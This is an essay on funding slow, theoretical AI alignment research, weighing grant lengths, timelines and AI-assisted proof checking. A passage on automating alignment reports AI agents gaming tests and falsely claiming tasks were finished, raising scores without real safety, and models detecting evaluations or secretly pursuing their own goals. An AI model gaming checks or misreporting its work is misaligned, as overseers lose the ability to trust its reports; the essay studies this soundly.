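In a comment on a MATS report about the talent that technical safety teams need, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected to the Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowship's requirement that applicants provide a technical specification of their proposed research. He argued that the field needs ideas that nobody can specify yet, so a student who can write the specification is probably proposing something else. His objection has little to do with grant length.

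Applicants also needed a supervisor who would vouch for their safety research. Benson-Tilsen suspected that professors would agree to this because it brought them a funded student. He knew something about roughly a dozen professors on a list of potential supervisors, and guessed that only one or two of them would happily support truly exploratory work. He wanted funders to tell students in writing that the money was for finding new approaches, that no journal or professor could yet judge success at this, and that impressing academics was optional.

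This fellowship lasts for several years, so its length should suit slow work. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the application could still exclude the theorist, because he would have to describe a definition of agency that he hasn't found yet. He could instead describe his test cases and the definitions he plans to compare, as he might for AISI, but then the funder would be judging the part of the project that least requires a patient funder.

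Kidd, who also gave out grants through Manifund, replied that even with far more money, he wasn't sure he should give talented young researchers no-questions-asked stipends for one to three years, because they might lack mentors, useful feedback or access to advanced models. He also asked why MIRI didn't offer such stipends itself. Benson-Tilsen, who wasn't speaking for MIRI, thought its leaders saw almost no existing research as promising and didn't expect this to change soon. If so, MIRI, which did the most to create agent foundations, had stopped funding it because of its leaders' beliefs, and longer grants from others wouldn't have changed their minds.

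The two men later came closer to agreeing. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Benson-Tilsen wrote that someone with $30,000 a year could start thinking about alignment from scratch, whereas a MATS participant soon has to apply for an extension, write a grant proposal and choose among fashionable topics. Kidd still thought that mentorship and criticism from peers were extremely valuable, but he agreed that people shouldn't have to write competitive proposals so early. He wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore without the pressure of six-month grants.

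Good mentors are hard to find, which limits how far Kidd's version could spread. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers was holding organisations back. Mentorship also tends to go to people who already have results. Labenz says in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, that applicants to MATS in practice need some tangible research output to get in. A newcomer with a partly developed theory may therefore be unable to get the mentor who would make a long stipend seem safe.

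A funder could also try stipends of $30,000 a year without settling the argument first, since supporting eleven people for three years would cost just under $1 million. If about half of them had a mentor, the funder would also get some evidence about Kidd's objection.

### Security for researchers and room for newcomers

Ryan Carey argues on the Effective Altruism Forum for grants of two to five years, mainly because they would give researchers more job security, which people value more as they get older or have children. Grantmakers may overlook this benefit because they usually have permanent jobs. Longer grants would also save time for applicants and evaluators and let researchers plan further ahead. Carey adds that job security is cheap to provide to people who have gone years without a refusal, since they would probably have won the money anyway and would return what they didn't need.

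Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, disagreed. Chen said that government workers, tenured professors and employees of big technology companies have the most secure jobs and seem to be the least productive. Chen also argued that funding one experienced person for three years could shut out a better newcomer. Chen added that effective altruism exists to help people and animals in need, and that its workers' comfort matters mainly as a means to that.

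The productivity comparison is weak, because those jobs differ from grants in many other ways. One person replied by citing studies in which insecure work made people less productive and less healthy. They had left grant-funded work largely for lack of security and had heard the same complaint from other grantees. Short grants can also shut out good candidates, such as parents and people with large mortgages. Chen's point about newcomers is better, but it depends on how funders choose them. If newcomers also have to show results within a year, the money that short grants free up will go mostly to newcomers with fast projects.

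Chen's other objection is that most funders in the movement raise money only a year at a time. Donors complain if funders hold on to the money, and they also change their minds about where to give, as Chen did in moving some personal giving from global health to work on the long-term future. One grant programme for community organisers briefly offered two-year renewals, then dropped them because its funding was uncertain. These problems apply less to a large foundation.

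Some people in the discussion thought good relationships with grantmakers could replace long grants if grantees knew what would earn them another one. An Open Philanthropy grantee replied that since the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor, few grantees he knew of could say what would earn them more money or when they would hear. Another participant misjudged how much money was available, applied late, was refused, and had to stop safety research for a while. This person could cope with an uncertain income given six months' warning.

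Carey's argument supports longer grants for everyone, including people who build evaluations, so it doesn't support the claim that funding favours fast work. But secure funding matters more when results are slow. In the waiting-time model, the average sound evaluation agenda has a result before its first annual renewal, while the average sound theory agenda reaches its fourth renewal before it has one. A theorist therefore needs either a long grant or several reviewers in a row who are willing to renew a grant that has produced no results.

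### The case for fast feedback

Several of Wentworth's critics agree that researchers choose problems they can make progress on, and think researchers should do this. One reason is that theorists can go wrong for years without noticing. An opponent of agent foundations wrote that work in the area had assumed unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between an agent's thinking and the outside world. In this critic's view, alignment research became grounded only when people started experimenting on real models, and waiting too long to do so was the field's worst intellectual mistake.

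A defender answered that idealised assumptions are normal. The standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function, for example, also sets no limit on their size. Theorists in agent foundations had themselves studied what happens when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, while most machine learning researchers ignored the question. This is a good defence of idealisation, but theorists still need a way to find out when an assumption has misled them.

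When asked how he gets feedback from reality, Benson-Tilsen said that he looks at minds and thinks about them. He doesn't think language models are minds, so he means human minds, which he believes people can study best through introspection. Introspection may be a good source of ideas, but it gives funders poor evidence because nobody else can repeat it.

A common example in the philosophical part of the dispute is Einstein, who spent about ten years on the ideas that became special relativity. A funder who wanted results every year might have given up on him. But Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his life, and Darwin, another common example, sent at least 7,591. Nobody in the discussion knew how many were about science. If many were, both men received years of criticism from colleagues before publishing any results, and a funder could reasonably ask theorists which colleagues read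 and criticise their drafts.

Another criticism is that patient researchers can spend years on the wrong problem. One commenter thought that researchers had stuck with failing approaches about as often as they had chosen problems for being easy. Experts disagree about which problems are central. Paul Christiano, for example, once published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, about the risks from AI. Most people must therefore be wrong in some way about what the hard part is, and someone who is wrong about it can waste all five years of a five-year grant. The commenter also defended working on simplified versions of a problem, which is how mathematicians and engineers often start on a hard one.

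The same commenter recalled that decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, and asked for corrections to that figure. As the commenter understood it, MIRI's leaders around 2012 believed several problems had to be solved, and they worked so much on decision theory partly because it was the problem they could best hire people for.

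This is one person's hedged recollection, but if it is right, it complicates both sides of the dispute. MIRI chose its problem for convenience, as Wentworth says the rest of the field does, and still ended up with some of the slowest feedback in alignment. It can be easy to recruit people for a problem that is well defined and that mathematicians enjoy, even if nobody will know for a decade whether the answer helps. Longer grants would protect such work from an early review, but they wouldn't stop people from choosing it for convenience.

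### What would tell the causes apart

There are at least four explanations for why so few people do slow work. Each predicts something that the others don't.

| Possible cause | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Short grants | Researchers who get three years instead of one, by lot, choose slower projects |
| Reviewers' beliefs | With grant length fixed, the same theory proposals succeed more often before a different panel |
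| Jobs at AI companies | Theory's share is much higher among people who don't work for these companies |
| Real differences in promise | Theory projects that barely won funding later prove no more useful than experimental ones that barely won it |

Existing counts allow a rough version of the test for company jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 90 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Excluding them raises theory's share only from 2.0% to 2.3%. The list probably misses many company researchers, but adding them wouldn't change the share among everyone else. So employment at these companies can't be the main reason that theory is rare outside them. It could still have an indirect effect if people on grants choose topics that might later help them get a job at one of these companies.

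Short grants probably don't explain most of the tilt towards fast-feedback work either. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two of the conferences in 2026, only 150 had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder on a prepared list. The search missed some links, but most of the authors probably weren't relying on an alignment funder to renew their grants. They had other reasons to prefer quick results, including the conferences' own deadlines. The largest loss of theorists in the staff counts came when MIRI's leaders lost hope in alignment research, and had nothing to do with an expiring grant.

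Short grants could seriously harm theory without much affecting the field's overall balance. Suppose they have driven away 12 theorists, as many as remain in the staff count. Without that loss there would be 24, but they would still make up only 4% of the field. Someone looking at the totals could easily miss that half the theorists had left.

Reviewers' beliefs clearly matter. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered all single projects the same range of lengths, so its higher bar for conceptual work came from its staff's beliefs. But its favourite topics included some theory, and it later funded Resolution, so it seems to have preferred some theories to others rather than simply avoiding slow work.

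It is hardest to test whether those preferences are correct. A different panel might approve more theory because its members understand it better, or because they are theorists who favor their own field. To find out, a funder would have to compare the projects that narrowly won funding. If reviewers had been unfairly strict with theory, the theory projects in this group should turn out better on average than the experimental ones. But with so few theorists, there may be only a handful of such theory projects each year, and judging how useful they were could take a decade.

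The effect of grant length would be much quicker to measure. A funder could select 40 independent researchers for one-year grants, then randomly choose 20 of them to get three years instead. At $60,000 a year each, the extra time would cost $2.4 million. A month later, the funder could ask all 40 for a new plan and have people who didn't know who got the longer grants estimate when each project would produce its first checkable result. The funder would learn within a few months whether longer grants had led people to choose slower work, but not whether the slower work was any good.

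## How AI-assisted research and short timelines change the calculation

A theorist who started one of those three-year grants in early 2027 would finish in early 2030. By then, AI systems may do in days the proofs that would have taken him months, so he could find out much sooner whether his definition of agency is worth pursuing. But companies may also have built AI far more capable than people before he has anything useful to tell them. Faster progress in AI makes both outcomes more likely.

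### What AI now does in mathematics

When Resolution launched in 2026, its founders saw signs that automated alignment research might now be possible. AI had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and coding agents had improved so quickly since late 2025 that AI could run experiments by itself. The system that disproved the conjecture worked alone on a large set of well-defined problems, but Resolution expects to start with people and AI systems gradually building a larger piece of work together.

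By late September 2026, OpenAI had a batch of unpublished mathematical results produced by AI. Torres (2026) reported in *No. 027*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, that nine researchers, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, had formed a group to advise OpenAI on how to release them.

The Erdős result was a refutation, and a funder of slow theory could learn a lot from AI that is good at refuting unsound ideas. The original waiting-time model assumed that an unsound agenda never produces anything, so a year without results lowered the funder's confidence that a theory agenda was sound from 30% to 25%. Suppose instead that AI can refute half of the unsound theory agendas within a year and never refutes a sound one. An agenda with neither a result nor a refutation after a year would then have a 40% chance of being sound, so the funder would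 be slightly more confident in it than at the start. This works only if the theorist has stated his ideas precisely enough for an AI system to refute them.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof as code. A small program at the core of Lean then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions, and theorems that Lean has already accepted. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

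Lean would have rejected Wentworth and Lorell's faulty 2025 proof about natural latents at once if someone had translated it into code.

But Lean can't check whether a definition captures what its author meant. Suppose the theorist defines an agent as a system that consistently ranks a few options and, for each option, has another that it ranks higher. Nothing meets this definition, because one option is always at the top of the ranking. Lean will still accept a proof that every such agent lets people switch it off, and also a proof that every such agent refuses, because there are no agents to serve as counterexamples to either claim.

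Other mistakes are harder to spot. For convenience, Lean's main mathematics library treats any number divided by zero as zero. If the theorist defines an agent's competence as what it achieves divided by the effort it uses, an agent that succeeds with no effort gets a competence of zero, so his theorems about highly competent agents would not apply to it.

He can catch some of these mistakes by also checking examples in Lean. He might prove that a chess program meets his definition and that a thermostat doesn't. But those proofs would be about mathematical descriptions of the two machines. Someone still has to judge whether the descriptions leave out anything important, which is fairly easy for a thermostat and very hard for a large neural network.

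### Can proofs filter out false progress?

Resolution thinks theory makes it possible to automate more of alignment research. AI systems can produce far more work than people can read, so researchers need ways to discard work that only looks like progress. If the only test is a score, an AI system may find a way to raise the score without making anything safer. A research group that combines theory and experiments can also check whether a proof supports the claim. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

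A second filter could greatly increase the share of claims that are true. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. If experiments pass all the true claims and a fifth of the false ones, 280 claims remain, and 36% of them are true. If attempts at proof then pass all the true claims and a fifth of the remaining false ones, 136 claims remain, and 74% of them are true.

The benefit depends on the two filters making different mistakes. If the theorist's definition of agency omits something important and he designs his experiments around the same definition, a false claim could easily pass both. Resolution accepts that its proofs will be about simplified versions of real systems, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt, which an experiment could reduce. Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time.

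Two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also helped write the most detailed case against relying on automation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI research agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear standard of success. People are good at some fuzzy tasks, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, but much worse at judging how far an experiment on a small model applies to a more capable one. Alignment research depends on many judgements like the latter.

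Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors on these tasks to be harder to find than people's. If developers train agents on human approval, the surviving errors will be those that human reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model under examination that it was in a test. Agents already give misleading reports when they fail. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

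More papers may not help, because they can all share the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% belief that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, then reads ten reassuring papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if they all depend on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability falls only to about 5%.

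In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 persuaded them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on correcting mistakes this way, because someone may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The most convincing evidence about an agenda could therefore come too late for a funder to use, however long the grant.

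AI may also make theorems less informative in a renewal review. In the earlier example, 80% of sound theory agendas and 60% of unsound ones had a checkable result after a year, so a result raised the funder's belief that an agenda was sound from 30% to 36%. If AI increases those shares to 98% and 95%, a result raises that belief only to 31%. The theorist could bring dozens of Lean-checked theorems to his review, and the funder would learn little from them about his definition.

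Apart from these doubts about judging research, it is unclear whether AI can come up with the ideas. A funder could test this by asking a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it hadn't seen. The model could measure how well each attempt worked, so if it failed, it probably lacked a good enough idea. Anyone who expects AI to find the theorist's definition should want to see it succeed first at a problem like this, where success is much easier to recognise.

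### Which steps stay slow

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (March 2026) forecast which kinds of alignment work AI would take over. The forecast depended largely on how precisely a task was specified and how easily the result could be checked. Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified work, such as running a planned experiment or proving a lemma by a known strategy, within 6 to 12 months. Finding a new proof strategy would take longer to automate.

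The hardest steps to automate come earlier. One is turning a vague worry, such as that a model is only pretending to be aligned, into a question precise enough to answer. Africa thought AI might make this about twice as fast by suggesting possible versions of the question, but that a person would still have to recognise the right one. Africa expected no large change within 18 months. Three of the five agendas Africa considered still lacked the right precise questions. Deciding which research directions are worth pursuing would probably be the last step to be automated.

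Africa also guessed that AI would take over well-defined mathematics 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. At the time, the best model solved 37.5% of the week-long, research-level problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, up from about 10% a few months earlier. OpenAI had its batch of new results by late September, so the guess may have been too cautious. The forecast about precise questions runs until September 2027 and will be harder to check, because Africa knew of no good benchmark for this skill.

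Even experimental work can stay slow when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Africa gives the example of debate research at Google DeepMind, which progressed slowly despite strong teams and access to automation. One unexpected problem was that juries of AI judges gave verdicts that were too similar.

Africa advises grantmakers to stop paying for routine execution and to fund open-ended technical work and people who can find precise questions. The theorist's grant would then cover his time and a budget for AI, but not assistants to write up routine proofs. This arrangement would shorten some parts of his timeline, but not the months he spends deciding whether a definition is any good.

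AI could also draw people away from questions like his. In September 2026, the biologist Samuel Rodriques published twelve hard problems for AI to solve in biology. Torres explains that each needed an answer that an ordinary laboratory could check within days to weeks. That rule is sensible for testing AI, but if alignment researchers also choose quickly checkable problems because their AI tools do best on them, the field could move towards fast feedback even if every grant lasted five years.

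### A deadline in the waiting-time model

Suppose alignment researchers need results before people build AI much more capable than humans, and they have D months. In the waiting-time model, this deadline works like a renewal review at month D, so a sound agenda's chance of producing a checkable result in time is 1 − e^(−D/τ), where τ is again its mean wait.

If 36 months remain and a sound theory agenda has a mean wait of 48 months, there is a 53% chance that the wait will end in time. If AI halves the mean wait to 24 months, the chance rises to 78%.

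It matters which part of the work AI speeds up. In the delayed version of the model, a theorist needs two years to find the right definitions, then waits an average of two more years for a result. The table compares AI that speeds up only the proofs with AI that speeds up only the search for definitions.

| Months left | Steady chance, 48-month wait | Steady chance, wait halved | Two-year delay, no AI | Two-year delay, proofs 10 times faster | Definitions twice as fast, proofs no faster |
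|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | 39% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| 36 | 53% | 78% | 39% | 99% | 63% |
| 60 | 71% | 92% | 78% | nearly 100% | 86% |

A theorist with 36 months left would gain most from faster proofs, but one with 24 months left would gain nothing from them, because he would still be looking for a definition when time ran out. The twofold improvement that Africa expects in finding precise questions would help him much more than a tenfold improvement in proving theorems.

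AI's help and the deadline are independent in these figures, but the same AI progress could both speed up research and bring the deadline forward. If AI halves the theorist's mean wait and also halves the time left, from 36 months to 18, his chance with a steady wait stays at 53%. His chance improves only if AI shortens his mean wait by a larger proportion than it shortens the time left.

A first result also isn't enough to make an AI system safer. If developers need a year to test and use it, only 24 of the 36 months are left for research. The chance of a useful result then falls from 53% to 39% if the wait for one stays the same, or from 78% to 63% if AI halves the wait. Resolution argues that no existing theory group has yet affected how companies train their most capable models, and describes the challenge of doing so within two or three years as immense.

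### Funding only what can finish

One response is to fund only research that is likely to produce something useful before the deadline. MxS's *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025) asked 48 experts from AI companies, governments and research groups which projects would have a substantial effect within two years, given unlimited money and talent. This question is useful for finding urgent work, but it excludes even a good theory of agency if the theory takes six years to develop.

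In the model, with two years left, a sound evaluation agenda has a 98% chance of producing a result in time, compared with 39% for a sound theory agenda with a steady wait. If the results are equally valuable, the funder should choose evaluations.

This position favours short grants. Suppose the funder gives the theorist one year, sees nothing promising and moves the money to a sound evaluation agenda. With 12 months left, that agenda has an 86% chance of a result. If the funder waits until month 18 to switch, the chance is 63%, and a two-year grant leaves no time to switch. A theorist whose earliest possible result is two years away would get nothing under this approach, unless unfinished work has some value.

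### Starting theory that AI systems can finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that unfinished work can be valuable because AI systems may be able to complete it. Even a very incomplete agenda gives people something to ask future AI systems to work on. Without it, they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, including research that would take people decades to make practical on their own.

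The calculation depends heavily on which research steps AI can do. Suppose AI systems take over the theorist's agenda in 24 months, 12 months before the deadline. The table shows the chance that a sound agenda produces a result by the deadline, depending on whether he works on it for the first 24 months.

| What AI speeds up | Theorist works for the first 24 months | Nobody works for the first 24 months |
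|---|---|---|
| Every step, tenfold, with a steady chance of success | 95% | 92% |
| Only the proofs, tenfold, after two years of finding definitions | 99% | 0% |

If AI can do every step, two years of the theorist's work raise the chance of a result by only three percentage points. His work may still have directed the AI systems towards the right problem, as Nesov suggests, but it saves little time. If people have to find the definitions, the result depends on his two years of work. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest if Africa is right that AI will prove theorems long before it can choose what to prove.

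Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter who disagreed with Nesov, thought short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. In the model with a steady wait, a sound theory agenda's chance of success falls to 10% only if about five months remain, or if 36 months remain but the mean wait for a result is 28 years. So a tenfold reduction seems too large for theory that might produce a result in four years. It is more reasonable for the research Nesov describes as decades from practical use, if AI can't speed it up.

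The same commenter's two stronger objections were that theory takes time away from work on today's systems and on policy, and that bad theory might do harm if AI systems build on it. Theorists also have an obvious interest in believing that AI will finish their work. The second table leaves all this out because it is based on the assumption that the agenda is sound.

Nesov's position affects what a theorist should deliver more than how long a grant should last. One or two years may be enough if the aim is a good handover, with precise definitions, the cases where each one fails, and the conjectures that seem most worth attacking. In the invented example at the start, the theorist had a folder of promising definitions and one counterexample after a year, which did little to impress a funder. A tidier version of that folder would be the main product of a grant like this.

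A funder could test the handover quickly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from a finished research project and measuring how well they continue it compared with people. A grantmaker could adapt this by asking an AI system to work on the theorist's next problem twice, once with his notes and once without. Mathematicians could then compare the two attempts without knowing which one used the notes. If the notes made no difference, the funder would have good reason to doubt that the handover would work.

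The theorist also needs access to capable AI. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, warned that a company's AI agents probably won't work on an agenda that its leaders don't respect. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that companies sell models nearly as good as their best and that anyone can use those models to work on a problem. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might eventually restrict their most capable models to a few trusted customers.

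That was in spring 2025. In 2026, Resolution wrote that some of the most capable models would not be widely available until long after companies developed them. It expects that outside groups may need strong security before companies will share such models, which is one of its reasons for being large. A theorist working alone could have a generous grant and still have to wait for a company to release the model he needs.

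Some slow research has a deadline for a different reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two AI systems might agree to accept the likely outcome of a fight without fighting. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) expects advanced AI systems to be better placed than people to carry out these changes, partly because they can make firmer commitments. The deadline arises because people or AI systems might first make other commitments that rule the changes out.

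Under this agenda, people can finish the theory after advanced AI arrives, as long as they keep that option open. The centre therefore plans to build evaluations that test for incompatible commitments, and to prepare for AI to take over more of the research. A funder could judge the evaluations after a year or two, even if the theory behind them takes much longer.

### Keeping some long grants in case there is more time

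Nobody knows the deadline, so a funder could also be wrong to plan only for an early one. David Manheim, another commenter on Nesov's post, wrote that AI much more capable than people could take a long time to arrive even if an early form of general AI comes soon. He thought people were treating their most likely scenario as almost certain and undervaluing research that would be useful in other scenarios.

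Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) proposes weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much good a given strategy could do in it. Suppose a funder thinks the deadline is equally likely to be two or ten years away. If the yearly chance of a result is constant, a sound theory agenda has a 39% chance of producing one in the first case and a 92% chance in the second, or 66% on average. A sound evaluation agenda averages 99%, so theory is the better choice if its result would be worth more than about 1.5 times as much as the evaluation result.

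If the funder thinks a result would do three times as much good in the two-year scenario, the theory's result has to be worth about 1.9 times the evaluation's. If the funder is certain that only two years remain, the required ratio rises to 2.5. Short timelines therefore count against slow theory in this model, but a funder who thinks a good theory of agency would be worth three times as much as an evaluation should support the theory work in all these cases.

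People might also choose to allow more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. With 13 years left, a sound theory agenda that takes 48 months on average to produce a result would have a 96% chance of producing one, even without help from AI.

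Other researchers have a different kind of AI in mind. Steven Byrnes, for example, has worked on much the same problem since 2019 (*My AGI safety research*, 2026). He thinks human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that works differently from language models and is more powerful than they are. If so, rapid progress in language models doesn't show how much time is left to prepare for AI based on that algorithm. A funder who finds this plausible has a reason to offer a longer grant, even if they don't expect AI progress in general to slow down.

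Someone who takes late deadlines seriously might give most theorists grants of one or two years and a few theorists grants of four or five. The long grants should go to agendas that need a long time to find definitions, since those gain most from uninterrupted work. With ten years left, an agenda in the delayed version of the model has a 98% chance of a result if funding continues throughout, but no chance if it stops after two years.

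The timing of payment also matters. One commenter on Chen's questions about grantmaking thought a crash in AI companies' value would probably make rapid self-improvement by AI much less imminent. That would give slow research more time to produce results, but the crash would also leave some of its funders with less money, which strengthens the case for paying long grants at the start.
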